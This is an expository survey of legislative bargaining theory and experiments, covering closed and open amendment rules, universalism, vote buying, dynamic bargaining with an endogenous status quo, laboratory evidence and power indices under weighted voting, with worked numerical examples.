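The expected number of rounds lost before agreement is (n − 1 − k)/k, where n is the number of members and k the number of endorsers. With 51 members, the expected delay would be one round if there were 25 endorsers, but it is 43/7, or about 6.14 rounds, with seven. With 101 members, the formulas give ten endorsers and an expected delay of nine rounds. The delay grows roughly with the square root of the number of members, while under the closed rule agreement is immediate in a legislature of any size.

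Shares are also less equal than Baron and Ferejohn expected, though still more equal than under the closed rule. For very large legislatures, the formulas imply that a patient proposer keeps about a quarter of the total if its division passes, compared with about half under the closed rule. But with 51 members, the first proposer's division has only a 14% chance of going straight to a final vote, so being the first proposer is worth 5.4 units, compared with 51 under the closed rule.

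Impatience changes these results considerably. Britz and Gersbach compare the closed and open rules for 51 members at three discount factors. The shares below are what members get if the proposal passes, while the expected payoffs also include the effects of amendments and delay. The supporters are the 25 partners who vote yes under the closed rule, or the endorsers under the open rule. All amounts are out of 100.

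| δ | Rule | Supporters | Proposer's share | Each supporter | Each other yes vote | Proposer's expected payoff | Each other member's expected payoff | Expected total | Rounds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Closed | 25 | 99.0 | 0.04 | – | 99.0 | 0.02 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.02 | Open | 50 | 50.0 | 1.00 | – | 50.0 | 1.00 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Closed | 25 | 75.5 | 0.98 | – | 75.5 | 0.49 | 100 | 0 |
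| 0.5 | Open | 10 | 47.1 | 4.80 | 0.33 | 9.6 | 0.47 | 33.3 | 4 |
| Near 1 | Closed | 25 | 51.0 | 1.96 | – | 51.0 | 0.98 | 100 | 0 |
| Near 1 | Open | 7 | 26.9 | 5.40 | 1.96 | 5.4 | 1.89 | 100 | 6.14 |

When δ is 0.02, losing a round destroys almost all the value, so the proposer makes sure that all 50 others will endorse its proposal. Its share is then 1/(1 + (n − 1)δ), the same as under unanimity when the party that refuses proposes next, because here too anyone who declines to endorse becomes the next proposer. The number of endorsers falls quickly as δ rises, to 41 at 0.03 and 25 at 0.08. Baron and Ferejohn expected the decline to stop at 25, but in Britz and Gersbach's equilibria the number falls to 10 at 0.5 and eventually to 7.

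The middle case is the worst for the open rule. At δ = 0.5, the members lose four rounds on average, and two thirds of the value disappears. Before the first draw, each member expects 0.65 units, compared with 1.96 under the closed rule. Even members who aren't drawn as proposer get slightly less under the open rule, 0.47 instead of 0.49, because the delay outweighs the benefit of a more equal division.

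A δ of 0.5 means that each round of delay halves the value of an agreement, which is extreme for most legislatures. At δ = 0.95, Britz and Gersbach's formulas again give seven endorsers, and delay still destroys about 23% of the expected total. In this case, the members who aren't drawn first do gain from the open rule, since they expect 1.4 units each instead of 0.9. A member's preference for the open rule can therefore depend on whether it already knows who will propose first.

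### How far the open-rule result extends

These figures come from one family of stationary equilibria, in which a proposer decides how many members get each share but assigns the shares at random. An amender takes the largest share and randomly reassigns the rest. Britz and Gersbach also start with a simplified game in which an amendment replaces the earlier proposal without a vote.

Restoring that vote creates a difficulty, because a member choosing between two divisions has to consider both its share in each and how likely each is to win an endorsement. A smaller share in a division that will soon pass may be worth more than a larger share in one that won't. Baron and Ferejohn's rule that an indifferent member votes for the amendment doesn't specify what counts as indifference here. Britz and Gersbach show that their equilibria are also equilibria of the original game if everyone votes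 for the amendment. With five or more members, amenders can shuffle the shares so that a majority gets at least as much as before. With 15 or more patient members, the number of endorsers in any equilibrium of the corresponding family in the original game must be within one of √n.

They do not rule out other kinds of stationary equilibria, and Primo's result is a reason to expect some. They also do not prove that their family contains exactly one equilibrium for every δ, although they find exactly one in each of their numerical examples. The seven endorsers and 6.14 rounds are therefore best read as results for the case where proposers and amenders treat the other members alike. The underlying argument seems more robust than the exact numbers, because a proposer has a reason to buy some members' votes but not their endorsements whenever a vote costs less than an endorsement.

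In Britz and Gersbach's model, groups of seven or fewer patient members still have (n − 1)/2 endorsers in equilibrium, as Baron and Ferejohn predicted, so five-person laboratory experiments cannot distinguish the two accounts on this point. For larger groups of patient members, Britz and Gersbach predict that proposers will offer visibly different shares to endorsers and to other supporters, and that proposals will pass well under half the time.

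They also suggest a way to keep the equality of the open rule without the long delays. A large legislature could have a small, representative committee divide the budget under an open rule, then vote on the committee's decision under a closed rule. A committee of seven patient members would lose one round on average, compared with 6.14 for a full legislature of 51. But the committee's proposal would need 26 votes in the final ballot, at least 19 of them from outside the committee. If committee members cared only about their own districts, as the model assumes, they would offer 19 outside members just enough to win their votes and give the other 25 nothing. The suggestion therefore works only if committee members also care about other districts.

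## How many members share the benefits

In the closed-rule equilibrium, a proposer offers shares to just enough members to win and leaves everyone else with nothing. William Riker had already argued for this pattern in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). His size principle holds that a coalition dividing a fixed prize has no reason to include members whose votes it doesn't need, since their shares could go to the others. The coalition should therefore be a minimum winning one, meaning that it would lose its majority if any member left.

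Real legislatures often depart from the theory. *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms* (Weingast 1979) contrasts it with studies of Congress that found universal or unanimous coalitions behind bills distributing local benefits. Both the broad vote for such bills and the broad spread of their projects need explaining, and some models explain only the vote.

### Weingast's case for universalism

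Suppose five districts each want a project that is worth 10 to that district and costs 6, and all five share the taxes equally. If the legislature funds every project, each district receives 10, pays 6 and gains 4. If a bare majority of three funds only its own projects, the total cost is 18, or 3.6 per district. The three districts in the majority gain 6.4 each, and the other two pay 3.6 each and receive nothing. If all bare majorities are equally likely, each district has a 60% chance of being in the majority, and its expected gain is 0.6 × 6.4 − 0.4 × 3.6 = 2.4.

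Members who don't yet know whether they will be in the majority should therefore prefer a rule that funds everyone's project. A bare majority funds only three of the five worthwhile projects, so the total gain is 12 instead of 20. In a very large legislature, a bare majority would fund barely half of the projects, and universalism would nearly double each member's expected gain.

This depends on the projects being worth their cost. If each is worth only 5, every district loses 1 when all of them are funded, compared with an expected loss of 0.6 when only a random bare majority are. Yet a member who expects the other projects to pass still wants one for their own district, because the district would pay only 1.2 of its cost.

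The main objection is that universalism is attractive only before a coalition forms. Once three members have agreed to work together, they can have 6.4 each instead of 4. Weingast himself shows that the bare majorities form the core of this game. In the 100-unit game the core was empty because an excluded party could always outbid someone. Here the projects have a fixed size and members can't pay one another, so the two excluded members can't offer anyone more than 6.4.

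Weingast argues that legislators choose the rules, and that the norm of universalism is the rule that gives them the highest expected benefits. A majority could still break the norm, but repetition can give members a reason to keep to it. Suppose that a single breach ends the norm, and random bare majorities decide every later budget. Three members who break it each gain 2.4 once and then lose 1.6 on each later budget. They do better by keeping to the norm if δ, applied here from one budget to the next, is at least 0.6. This threshold is a project's cost divided by its value, so it is the same for a legislature of any size.

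The calculation assumes that members of today's winning coalition may be left out of later ones. If the same three members expect to stay together, they get 6.4 every time and have no reason to include anyone else. Repetition therefore supports universalism better where alliances shift than where one disciplined party holds a lasting majority.

### Buying more votes than necessary

Oversized coalitions can also form without any norm. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) shows that buying a supermajority can cost less than buying a bare majority if a rival has a last chance to break up the coalition.

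*Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) gives an example with seven legislators who very slightly prefer the status quo. One lobby offers them payments to pass a bill. A second lobby, which would pay up to 12 to defeat the bill, then makes counteroffers. All payments are in whole units. If the first lobby buys four votes, its rival needs to win back only one of them, so each must cost the rival at least 13, for a total of 52. If the first lobby buys all seven, the rival has to win back four, so it is enough that any four together cost at least 13. Three payments of 3 and four of 4 achieve this for a total of 25. By the same reasoning, five votes cost 34 and six cost 28.

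Extra votes are less useful if legislators dislike the bill, because the lobby must also compensate each one for supporting it. If every legislator's preference for the status quo is worth 19.5, four votes cost 128 and seven would cost 158, so a bare majority is cheapest. If the rival lobby would pay up to 60, the cheapest coalition has six members and costs 238. Coalitions should therefore be larger when the rival lobby cares more and smaller when legislators oppose the bill.

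Groseclose and Snyder concluded that bare majorities should be rare. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found that one of their conditions for a bare majority was wrong. In *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000), Groseclose and Snyder accepted the correction and showed that their condition holds if the winning lobby leaves some of its supporters unpaid.

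A more basic criticism, which Fehrler and Schneider take from Grossman and Helpman, is that nothing obliges lobbies to take turns. When three legislators are nearly indifferent and a rival is willing to pay 2, a lobby that moves first buys all three votes for 5. If both lobbies move simultaneously, that lobby buys all three votes only a quarter of the time and two otherwise, and its offers average 2.25 in total. It spends much less but accepts a small risk of losing. In the laboratory, lobbies bought supermajorities, though often not of the size predicted.

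### Combining local projects with a collective good

A proposer can also win broad support by spending on something that benefits everyone. *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods* (Volden and Wiseman, 2007) models a legislature that divides a budget between local projects and a collective good under the closed rule. Each unit of collective spending is worth 1 to every member, and each unit of local spending is worth α to the member whose district receives it.

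If α is below 1, the proposer spends everything on the collective good. If α is very high, the result is the familiar one in which a bare majority shares out local projects. For values in between, the proposer spends just enough on the collective good to satisfy everyone else and puts the rest into its own district, and the bill passes unanimously.

With five members, δ = 0.9 and a budget of 100, the intermediate case gives these divisions:

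| Value of local spending (α) | Collective good | Proposer's district | Other districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 73 | 27 | 0 |
| 2 | 78 | 22 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 82 | 18 | 0 |

Collective spending rises as members care more about local projects. A member who votes no has a one-in-five chance of proposing next and securing a project for its own district. The more the member values that project, the more collective spending it requires to vote yes.

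The proposer gains more in a larger legislature. With 51 members and α = 2, the proposer's district receives 74 units instead of 22, and the vote is still unanimous because a member who refuses has only a 1-in-51 chance of proposing next. The open rule, which allows amendments, reduces this advantage. In the five-member case with α = 2, Volden and Wiseman's formula gives the proposer's district about 5 units under this rule, and the bill still passes without delay. Members choosing a rule in advance would therefore prefer the open rule here, but they prefer the closed rule when the budget contains only local projects and amendments cause harmful delay.

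Volden and Wiseman (2008) corrected the published boundaries between the three cases in *Erratum to "Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods"*. They had originally compared the proposer's payoffs in different equilibria instead of checking whether a proposer could gain by switching to another kind of proposal while everyone else's strategy stayed the same. The examples above pass this check. With five members, for instance, replacing collective spending with payments to two partners helps the proposer only if α is above 3.

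This model explains why a spending bill might pass unanimously, but not why nearly every district would get a project, since in the model only the proposer's district gets one. Vote buying fits the wide spread of projects better, if the payments are local projects.

The evidence that Volden and Wiseman discuss does not settle which explanation is right. They cite Volden and Carrubba's study of coalitions in 24 parliamentary democracies between 1955 and 1998, which found that oversized coalitions were more common where legislatures were larger, bills were harder to pass and trading local projects was more costly. Volden and Carrubba took this as support for their earlier model of vote trading, but Volden and Wiseman point out that the findings also fit their own model. It is also impossible to tell from a coalition's size how its members divided the money.

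Volden and Wiseman also cite Kousser's finding that term limits for American state legislators sometimes increased local spending, although supporters expected them to eliminate special-interest legislation. In the intermediate case, a reform that lowers α from 2.5 to 1.5 would raise the proposer's local spending from 18 units to 27. The match is suggestive, but a test of the mechanism would also need to show that the extra money went to the districts of those who wrote the bills.

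### When this year's division is next year's status quo

In the models so far, a failed proposal leads to another attempt to divide the same money. But many laws, such as those on entitlements, stay in force until the legislature changes them. Suppose a legislature divides a new 100 units every year. A randomly drawn member proposes a division, and if the proposal fails, last year's division applies again. Members now have to consider how this year's division will affect their bargaining position next year.

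In *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (2001) and *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game* (2004), Kalandrakis finds an equilibrium for three members in which, eventually, every proposer takes everything. Suppose last year's division was 70 for A, 30 for B and nothing for C. If A proposes to take all 100, C votes yes, because C gets nothing this year either way and the new division improves C's prospects. If C proposes next year, B will have nothing to lose and will let C take all 100. Under the old division, C would have had to give B 30. By Kalandrakis's formulas, with δ = 0.9, the change is worth about 11 units to C, counted from next year.

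B can take everything in the same way. If C proposes first, it gives B 30 and keeps 70, and the situation repeats with A as the member who has nothing. Each year there is therefore a two-thirds chance that one member takes everything. From any starting division, this takes at most two and a half years on average to happen, and after that each year's proposer takes the whole budget. Eraslan, Evdokimov and Zápal (2022), in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining*, call this the rotating dictator equilibrium. *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo* extends the result to larger committees, where the proposer takes everything from the third period on, whatever the members' patience or recognition probabilities.

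In *On dynamic compromise*, Bowen and Zahran (2012) find an equilibrium in which more than a bare majority keeps a share. The members in their model dislike risk, which makes rotation unattractive. To illustrate, if a member's satisfaction is the square root of its share of the budget, a steady third is worth 0.58 a year, while a one-in-three chance of everything is worth 0.33. Compromise also requires members who are neither too patient nor too impatient, and a starting division that is not too unequal. From an unequal start, the legislature may move progressively towards no compromise, and fear of this sustains sharing. The range of discount factors that allows compromise widens as the legislature grows.

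Members may share the benefits widely even if they are not averse to risk. Anesi and Seidmann (2015), in *Bargaining in Standing Committees with an Endogenous Default*, prove that under any quota short of unanimity, sufficiently patient members can adopt almost any division in the first period and keep it forever, as long as it gives something to at least a winning majority.

Suppose, for example, that three members, A, B and C, expect only three divisions to last: 40/40/20, 20/40/40 and 40/20/40, with the shares in the order A, B, C. If they adopt any other division, the next proposer replaces it with one of these three. A chooses the first, B the second and C the third. Suppose 40/40/20 is in force and C offers B the whole 100 for a year. B would gain 60 that year but would then have a one-in-three chance of ending up with 20, so its expected share in later years would fall from 40 to 33⅓.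 If δ is at least 0.9, B refuses, and all three continue to share.

Very wasteful divisions can last for the same reason. If the three lasting divisions are 4/4/2, 2/4/4 and 4/2/4, the members throw away 90 units every year, and patient members (δ above about 0.993) still won't risk a change. This cannot happen under unanimity, where Anesi and Seidmann show that expected payoffs are unique and match those in Baron and Ferejohn's model.

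The assumptions compare as follows:

| Model | Attitude to risk | Patience | Starting division | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalandrakis, three members | Neutral | Any | Any that uses the whole budget | Each proposer takes everything |
| Bowen and Zahran | Averse | Intermediate | Not too unequal | More than a bare majority shares |
| Anesi and Seidmann, quota below unanimity | Neutral or averse | High | Any | Almost any division that gives a majority something |

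Kalandrakis's result and Anesi and Seidmann's can both hold under the same rules when members are patient and risk-neutral. The results differ in what members expect of one another, including how they vote when they are indifferent. Rotating dictators require members who have nothing to vote yes on proposals that still give them nothing. In the example of lasting sharing, C could propose replacing 40/40/20 with 20/40/40, which would leave B's share unchanged. The old division stays in place only because B votes no.

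Anesi and Seidmann note that when appropriations bills in Congress depart from the size principle, they tend to include too many members rather than too few. This counts against rotating dictators as a description of Congress. It only weakly supports their own model, which allows both wide sharing and a bare majority taking everything.

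## What people do in laboratory legislatures

Records of real legislatures rarely show what members expected to get if a vote failed, so economists have tested these models in the laboratory. Three to seven people, usually students, play the Baron–Ferejohn game, dividing a sum of money that usually shrinks after each failed proposal. They play ten to thirty games for real money, and most experiments reshuffle the groups after each game so that people bargain with strangers. Researchers often ask every member to write a proposal before the proposer is drawn, which shows what each of them would have done as proposer.

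### Closed and open rules with five members

Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2003) ran the first experiment to compare the closed and open rules, in *Bargaining in Legislatures: An Experimental Investigation of Open versus Closed Amendment Rules*. Groups of five divided $25, which lost 20% of its value with each extra round. Most groups played 15 games under one rule. The same five people stayed together but got new ID numbers for each game, so they couldn't tell who had treated them well or badly before.

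| | Closed rule, predicted | Closed rule, observed | Open rule, predicted | Open rule, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share | $17 | $8.30 | $13 | $6.21 |
| Next-highest share | $4 | $6.62 | $6 | $5.47 |
| Proposals leaving two members with almost nothing | 100% | 65% | 100% | 4% |
| Games settled in the first round | 100% | 96% | 50% | 75% |

The observed shares are averages over accepted proposals, and the figures for proposals that left two members with almost nothing come from the last five games. The open rule made shares more equal and agreement slower, as Baron and Ferejohn predicted. But under both rules the proposer premium was far smaller than predicted. Under the closed rule, proposers got $1.68 more than the next-best-paid member instead of the predicted $13 more.

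Open-rule proposers also included more members than the theory predicts, which explains why their proposals passed more often. Members offered less than $4 always chose to amend, and proposals that included more members left few people with such low offers. Including more members made sense given how little proposers asked for. Fréchette and colleagues estimate that proposers who left out one member or nobody could expect about $6.10, compared with about $5 if they left out two, because the extra money they kept didn't make up for the higher risk of an amendment.

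Under both rules, members rejected every first-round share below $4 and accepted nearly every share of $5 or more. Yet in equilibrium, a member who rejects an offer can expect $4 under the closed rule and $6 under the open rule. Members seem to have compared offers with an equal fifth of the money, regardless of what they could expect from waiting.

Later experiments show much the same pattern. *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021) analysed the data from all majority-rule experiments on Baron and Ferejohn's game through 2018. Minimum winning coalitions are the most common, proposers demand more for themselves than they offer others, and most groups agree without delay. Experience and communication bring outcomes closer to the stationary equilibrium.

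Behavior after a failed vote fits that equilibrium less well. Baranski and Morton find that people retaliate against the failed proposer and those who supported the proposal. This resembles a mild form of the punishments in Baron and Ferejohn's history-dependent equilibria. Proposers who expect retaliation have a reason to ask for less.

### Letting bargainers talk

Non-binding messages give proposers a much larger share, although in theory they should change nothing, because everyone can already work out what a vote is worth. Agranov and Tergiman (2014), in *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, had groups of five divide 250 tokens under the closed rule, with the same 20% shrinkage. The equilibrium gives the proposer 170. In the last five games, proposers averaged 110 tokens without messages and 144 when members could write to one another before the proposal. First proposals passed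 about equally often, 87% of the time without messages and 85% with them.

Most of the talk was about the price of a vote. A member would tell the proposer, for example, that they would vote yes for 50 tokens, and the proposer would usually pick the two members who asked for the least. Members sent almost 90% of these messages privately, although they could also write to the whole group. Prices fell by about ten tokens between the second game and the fifteenth, and members who had just been left out of a coalition asked for slightly less the next time. Members accepted 96% of offers that met their stated price.

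Baranski and Kagel (2015), in *Communication in legislative bargaining*, found an even larger effect, which didn't shrink, in groups of three dividing $30. In the last five games, proposers got $14.60 and the better-paid voter got $13.50 when there were no messages. When the proposer and each voter could exchange private messages, the shares were $19.00 and $9.60, close to the predicted $20 and $10. Voters asked proposers to exclude the other voter in more than 80% of the games from the second game onwards.

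When the two voters could also write to each other, the proposer's average fell only to $17.60. Many pairs planned to reject the proposal and then split the money equally, but 63% of these plans failed because one voter accepted the proposer's offer, which averaged $12.10. Accepting was probably a good choice, because the plan could work only if one of the two voters was drawn next. The chance of that was two-thirds, so a promised $15 was worth about $10 if the voter got nothing otherwise.

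Unanimity removes this competition between voters. In Agranov and Tergiman (2018), *Communication in bargaining games with unanimity*, talk removed the inefficiencies seen without it and led to equal splits, with no advantage for the proposer. Agranov (2020), in *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, attributes the contrast with majority rule to what people discuss. Under majority rule they mostly bargain privately over prices, while under unanimity they mostly talk publicly about fairness and equality. Talk helps groups under unanimity less when it risks a breakdown. In an experiment by Merkel and Vanberg that Agranov describes, every second of discussion raised the risk that the game would end without a proposal, and groups under unanimity talked longer and broke down more often than groups under majority rule.

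### Three or seven members

*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) provides the most direct evidence on group size. It tests Buchanan and Tullock's conjectures that reaching a decision costs more in larger groups and that requiring more members to agree raises the cost more sharply in those groups.

In the experiment, 101 people at Oxford played in groups of three or seven, under majority rule or unanimity. Groups of three divided £20, and groups of seven divided £50. Each failed round halved the money, and nobody could send messages. Every member wrote a proposal, the group voted on all of them, and then a random draw decided which one counted. The table covers first-round proposals over all 15 games.

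| | 3 members, majority | 7 members, majority | 3 members, unanimity | 7 members, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that failed | 12% | 25% | 26% | 33% |
| Yes votes by members other than the proposer | 67% | 59% | 84% | 91% |
| Yes votes on positive offers below an equal share | 54% | 51% | 57% | 75% |
| Proposer's demand, as a multiple of an equal share | 1.21 | 1.75 | 1.07 | 1.28 |
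| Predicted demand, as a multiple of an equal share | 2.5 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

Larger groups failed more often under both rules, which supports the first conjecture. Under majority rule, first-round failures alone would cost groups of seven about 12% of their money on average, compared with 6% for groups of three. The results count against the second conjecture, since unanimity raised the failure rate by 14 percentage points in groups of three but by only 8 in groups of seven.

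Miller and Vanberg attribute the higher failure rates to three causes combined: more people must agree, many people refuse less than an equal share, and proposers in larger groups demand more relative to an equal share.

Larger groups need more yes votes to pass a proposal, which matters most obviously under unanimity. If members of the larger groups had each voted yes independently 84% of the time, the rate in the smaller groups, only 35% of proposals would have passed. The actual pass rate was 67%, because members of the larger groups were more willing to vote yes.

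Under majority rule, needing more votes doesn't by itself make a proposal more likely to fail in a larger group. If each member other than the proposer votes yes independently with a probability of 67%, about nine proposals in ten pass with either three or seven members. But nearly half of the proposals in groups of seven offered money to exactly three partners, so a single refusal could defeat them. If each partner accepts with a probability of 80%, all three accept only about half the time, whereas a proposer in a group of three needs only one partner to accept.

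Miller and Vanberg had also expected individuals to bargain harder in large groups and under unanimity. They found little sign of this after controlling for the offers. Members of large groups under unanimity were more willing to accept offers.

The experiment had only two sessions for each combination of size and rule, so its exact numbers are uncertain. The effect of size is clearer under majority rule than under unanimity, where the failure rates differ by just 7 points. Agranov's survey treats the two unanimity rates as equal.

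### Harder games and equal splits

*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* tests how behaviour changes as it gets harder to predict what will happen after a proposal is rejected. Groups of three students at Caltech or the University of California, Irvine, had at most one, two or three rounds to divide a prize by majority rule. The prize did not shrink between rounds.

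In the main three-round game, everyone gets nothing if all the proposals fail, and the group learns one round ahead who will propose next. The first proposer should be able to keep everything with the vote of a member who won't propose next. The shorter games replace the later rounds with fallback payoffs. In these games, if every proposal fails, the first proposer and one responder each get 5 out of a prize of 100, and the other responder gets 90.

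With one round, the proposer should give 5 to the responder whose fallback is 5 and keep 95. With two rounds, the responder whose fallback is 90 is in the weaker position. If the first proposal fails, the second proposer, whose fallback is 5, could give the first proposer 5 in return for a vote and leave the responder whose fallback is 90 with nothing. The first proposer can therefore win that responder's vote without giving up anything.

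| | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-split proposals, Caltech | 15% | 25% | 60% |
| Equal-split proposals, Irvine | 14% | 51% | 83% |
| Single-partner offers made to the stronger responder, Caltech | 0% | 12% | 25% |
| Single-partner offers made to the stronger responder, Irvine | 1% | 66% | 46% |
| Proposer's share in offers to the weaker responder, Caltech | 77% | 69% | Just over 50% |
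| Proposer's share in offers to the weaker responder, Irvine | 70% | 56% | Just over 50% |

These figures are for experienced players. The three-round column covers games in which someone else would propose second. A split counts as equal if coalition members' shares differ by at most five percentage points, so 50, 50 and 0 counts, as do equal thirds.

Students at both Irvine and Caltech exploited a weak partner when they could easily identify one. In the two-round game, most single-partner offers at Irvine went to the wrong responder, apparently because a fallback of 5 looked weak. By the third round of added complexity, Irvine students chose partners almost at random. Caltech students, who tend to have stronger mathematical skills, did better but also moved towards equal splits.

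The three-round game also starts from equal fallbacks of zero, which might make equal division seem more natural. But this can't explain the whole change, because the one-round and two-round games have the same fallbacks and equal splits still became more common. At Irvine, the researchers also varied how much members of three-round games knew about the next proposer. Contrary to the theory, this made little difference to the first proposer's average share, which stayed between 41% and 44%.

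Voters also behaved differently when games had more rounds. In the one-round games, the inequality of a proposal had no detectable effect on votes once the researchers controlled for each voter's own share and bargaining strength. In the three-round games, unequal proposals clearly lost votes. Given how people voted at Caltech, the most profitable first proposal kept 76% for the proposer with one round, 69% with two and 53% with three. Proposers who offered close to half of the prize in the three-round game were therefore responding well to the voters they faced.

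### Why proposers get less than predicted

Inexperience explains the large size of early coalitions better than it explains how proposers divide money with their partners. In the closed-rule games of Fréchette and colleagues, the share of proposals leaving two members with almost nothing rose from 11% in the first two games to 73% in the last two. But from the fifth game onwards, proposers who did this kept about $10, and the amount did not move closer to the predicted $17. When Agranov and Tergiman doubled the number of games without messages to 30, proposers still took no more.

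Fréchette and colleagues also tried to speed up learning by adding a player who followed a computer algorithm and made increasingly selfish proposals. Over 25 games, the average share that proposers asked for rose to $12.05. Agranov and Tergiman point out that part of that increase came from the algorithm itself.

Fear of rejection partly explains why proposers ask for less than the equilibrium share. From the voting data, Fréchette and colleagues estimate that a proposer offering the equilibrium division of $17, $4 and $4 could expect only $7.76, because partners often reject $4. A proposer offering $15, $5 and $5 could expect $13.38, and that division passed all three times the algorithm proposed it. The risk of rejection is a good reason not to ask for $17, but it doesn't explain why proposers asked for only about $10.

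A general dislike of inequality does not explain the closed-rule results well. Partners readily vote for proposals that leave others with nothing, and when they can talk, they ask for such proposals. They do care how their share compares with the proposer's. Miller and Vanberg found that members were less likely to vote yes when the proposer took more, even after controlling for the members' own shares. But this concern depends on the setting. Baranski and Kagel estimate that an offer close to the equilibrium division had a 15% chance of acceptance without messages and an 86% chance with them. If people simply refused to accept so little, messages should not have made such a difference.

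Retaliation can't be the whole explanation either. In their games without messages, Baranski and Kagel changed the ID numbers after each failed proposal, so nobody could single out the failed proposer, yet the premium was still only about $1.

The evidence on how voters reason is mixed. In an experiment by Fréchette and Vespa, summarised by Agranov, about 90% of votes were consistent with accepting any share worth at least as much as a refusal. Voters can therefore respond to the value of waiting even if they don't calculate it exactly. But they may misjudge their chances of being the next proposer. Baranski and Kagel mention an explanation by Nunnari and Zápal that combines imperfect choices with the gambler's fallacy, here the mistaken belief that the last proposer is less likely to be drawn again. A voter who believes this will expect too much from a refusal.

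Breitmoser and Tan, also covered in Agranov's survey, compared the usual game with a single-round version that removed the need to look ahead by giving members their expected future payoffs if the vote failed. Purely selfish players should treat the games alike, but people behaved quite differently in the two. Breitmoser and Tan's best explanation was that people become more generous once their own payoff passes a reference point, so mistakes in looking ahead may not be the only cause.

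Uncertainty about how little other people will accept explains more of the pattern. In the earlier experiments that Agranov and Tergiman discuss, the average voter would accept close to the predicted amount, but individuals differed widely. A proposer who can't tell them apart has to offer extra to be safe. Messages let the proposer find the voters who will accept less and encourage them to compete, which is how proposers in the five-member games could take about 30% more without more of their proposals failing.

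## Voting weights, power indices and the right to propose

In most of these models and experiments, each member had one vote. In a parliament with disciplined parties, each party votes as a bloc, and some parties have more votes than others. Suppose a large party, L, has two votes, three small parties have one each, and a proposal needs three of the five votes. L can win with any one small party, and the three small parties can win without L. L can't necessarily expect twice a small party's share just because it has twice as many votes.

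### Three cooperative measures

A power index measures a party's influence from the voting rule alone. The Shapley–Shubik index is the Shapley value of the voting game. When the parties join one by one, L's votes bring the total up to the quota if L joins second or third, which happens in half of all orders, so L's index is 1/2. The small parties share the other half equally, with an index of 1/6 each.

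The Banzhaf index counts, for each party, the winning coalitions that would lose if that party left. L has six of these, three with one small partner and three with two. (The coalition of all four parties would still win without L.) Each small party has two, its pair with L and the coalition of the three small parties. The total is 12, so L's share is again 1/2 and each small party's is 1/6.

The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint of any coalition as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. A coalition's complaint is the amount it could secure alone minus what its members receive. If each small party gets s out of 100 units, L gets 100 − 3s. L and one partner are then 2s short of the 100 they could take, and the three small parties are 100 − 3s short. Raising s increases the first complaint and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when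 they are equal, at s = 20. The nucleolus therefore gives L 40 units and each small party 20, in proportion to their votes.

### The same parliament under the closed rule

Suppose the parties bargain under Baron and Ferejohn's closed rule, with δ near 1. If L expects 40 and each small party expects 20, each will vote for a proposal that gives it that amount. When L proposes, it needs only one partner, so it gives away 20 and keeps 80. When a small party proposes, it can give 40 to L or 20 to each of the other small parties, and it keeps 60 either way.

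If recognition is proportional to votes, L proposes 40% of the time and expects 32 from its own proposals. It needs another 8 from other parties' proposals to reach its expected payoff of 40, so the small parties must invite it in one-third of theirs (0.6 × 1/3 × 40 = 8). If all four parties are equally likely to propose, L expects only 20 from its own proposals, and the small parties must invite it in two-thirds of theirs. In both cases, L's expected payoff is 40 and each small party's is 20.

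The small parties adjust how often they invite L because the share L will accept depends on it. If they invited L less often, L would expect a smaller share and accept less than two small parties together, making it the better partner. If they invited L more often, it would demand more than two small parties together, and they would stop inviting it.

*On the Nucleolus as a Power Index* (Montero 2004) shows that the nucleolus is an equilibrium payoff in this game whenever L's recognition probability is at most one half. L can expect 50 units, its share under the Shapley–Shubik index, only if it proposes 60% of the time. If parties expected their index shares, a small party making a proposal would have to offer L 50 units but two other small parties only 33.3 in total, so it would not invite L.

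These are also the only stationary equilibrium payoffs. Eraslan proved uniqueness for members with equal votes, and Eraslan and McLennan (2013), in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in coalitional bargaining*, extended the result to any set of winning coalitions. Eraslan also proved that, among equally patient members, a higher recognition probability never lowers a member's payoff, though L's case shows that it may not raise it.

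### When votes have a common price

Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2005), in *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting*, argue that expected payoffs are usually proportional to votes. A proposer can replace a party with k votes by k parties with one vote each. If the larger party demands more per vote than the smaller ones, proposers stop including it in their coalitions, and its expected payoff falls until the demands per vote are equal. The shares in any one agreement still favour the proposer.

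The votes in this argument are usually the smallest whole numbers that produce the same winning coalitions as the seat counts. In Kalai's example of a parliament whose three parties hold 12, 38 and 49 seats, each party effectively has one vote.

The common price can fail if very small parties propose as often as large ones. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere's working version (2001) applies the model to the European Community's original Council of Ministers. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one, with 12 needed to pass a measure. Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome, because the other countries' votes always added up to an even number and so never to 11. But if all six countries are equally likely to propose, Luxembourg's expected share is 4.8 units out of 100. When it proposes, it buys the votes it needs for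 71.4 units and keeps 28.6. It gets nothing when another country proposes, because no one needs to buy its vote.

Payoffs can also fail to be proportional to votes when larger parties have no real substitutes. Montero's *Proportional payoffs in legislative bargaining with weighted voting* considers parties with 3, 2, 2 and 1 votes and a quota of five. The largest party needs only one of the middle parties to win, while the smallest is useful only in a coalition with both, so the largest and smallest compete for the middle parties. With recognition proportional to votes and δ near 1, the parties receive 35.7, 28.6, 28.6 and 7.1 percent, whereas proportional payoffs would be 37.5, 25, 25 and 12.5 percent.

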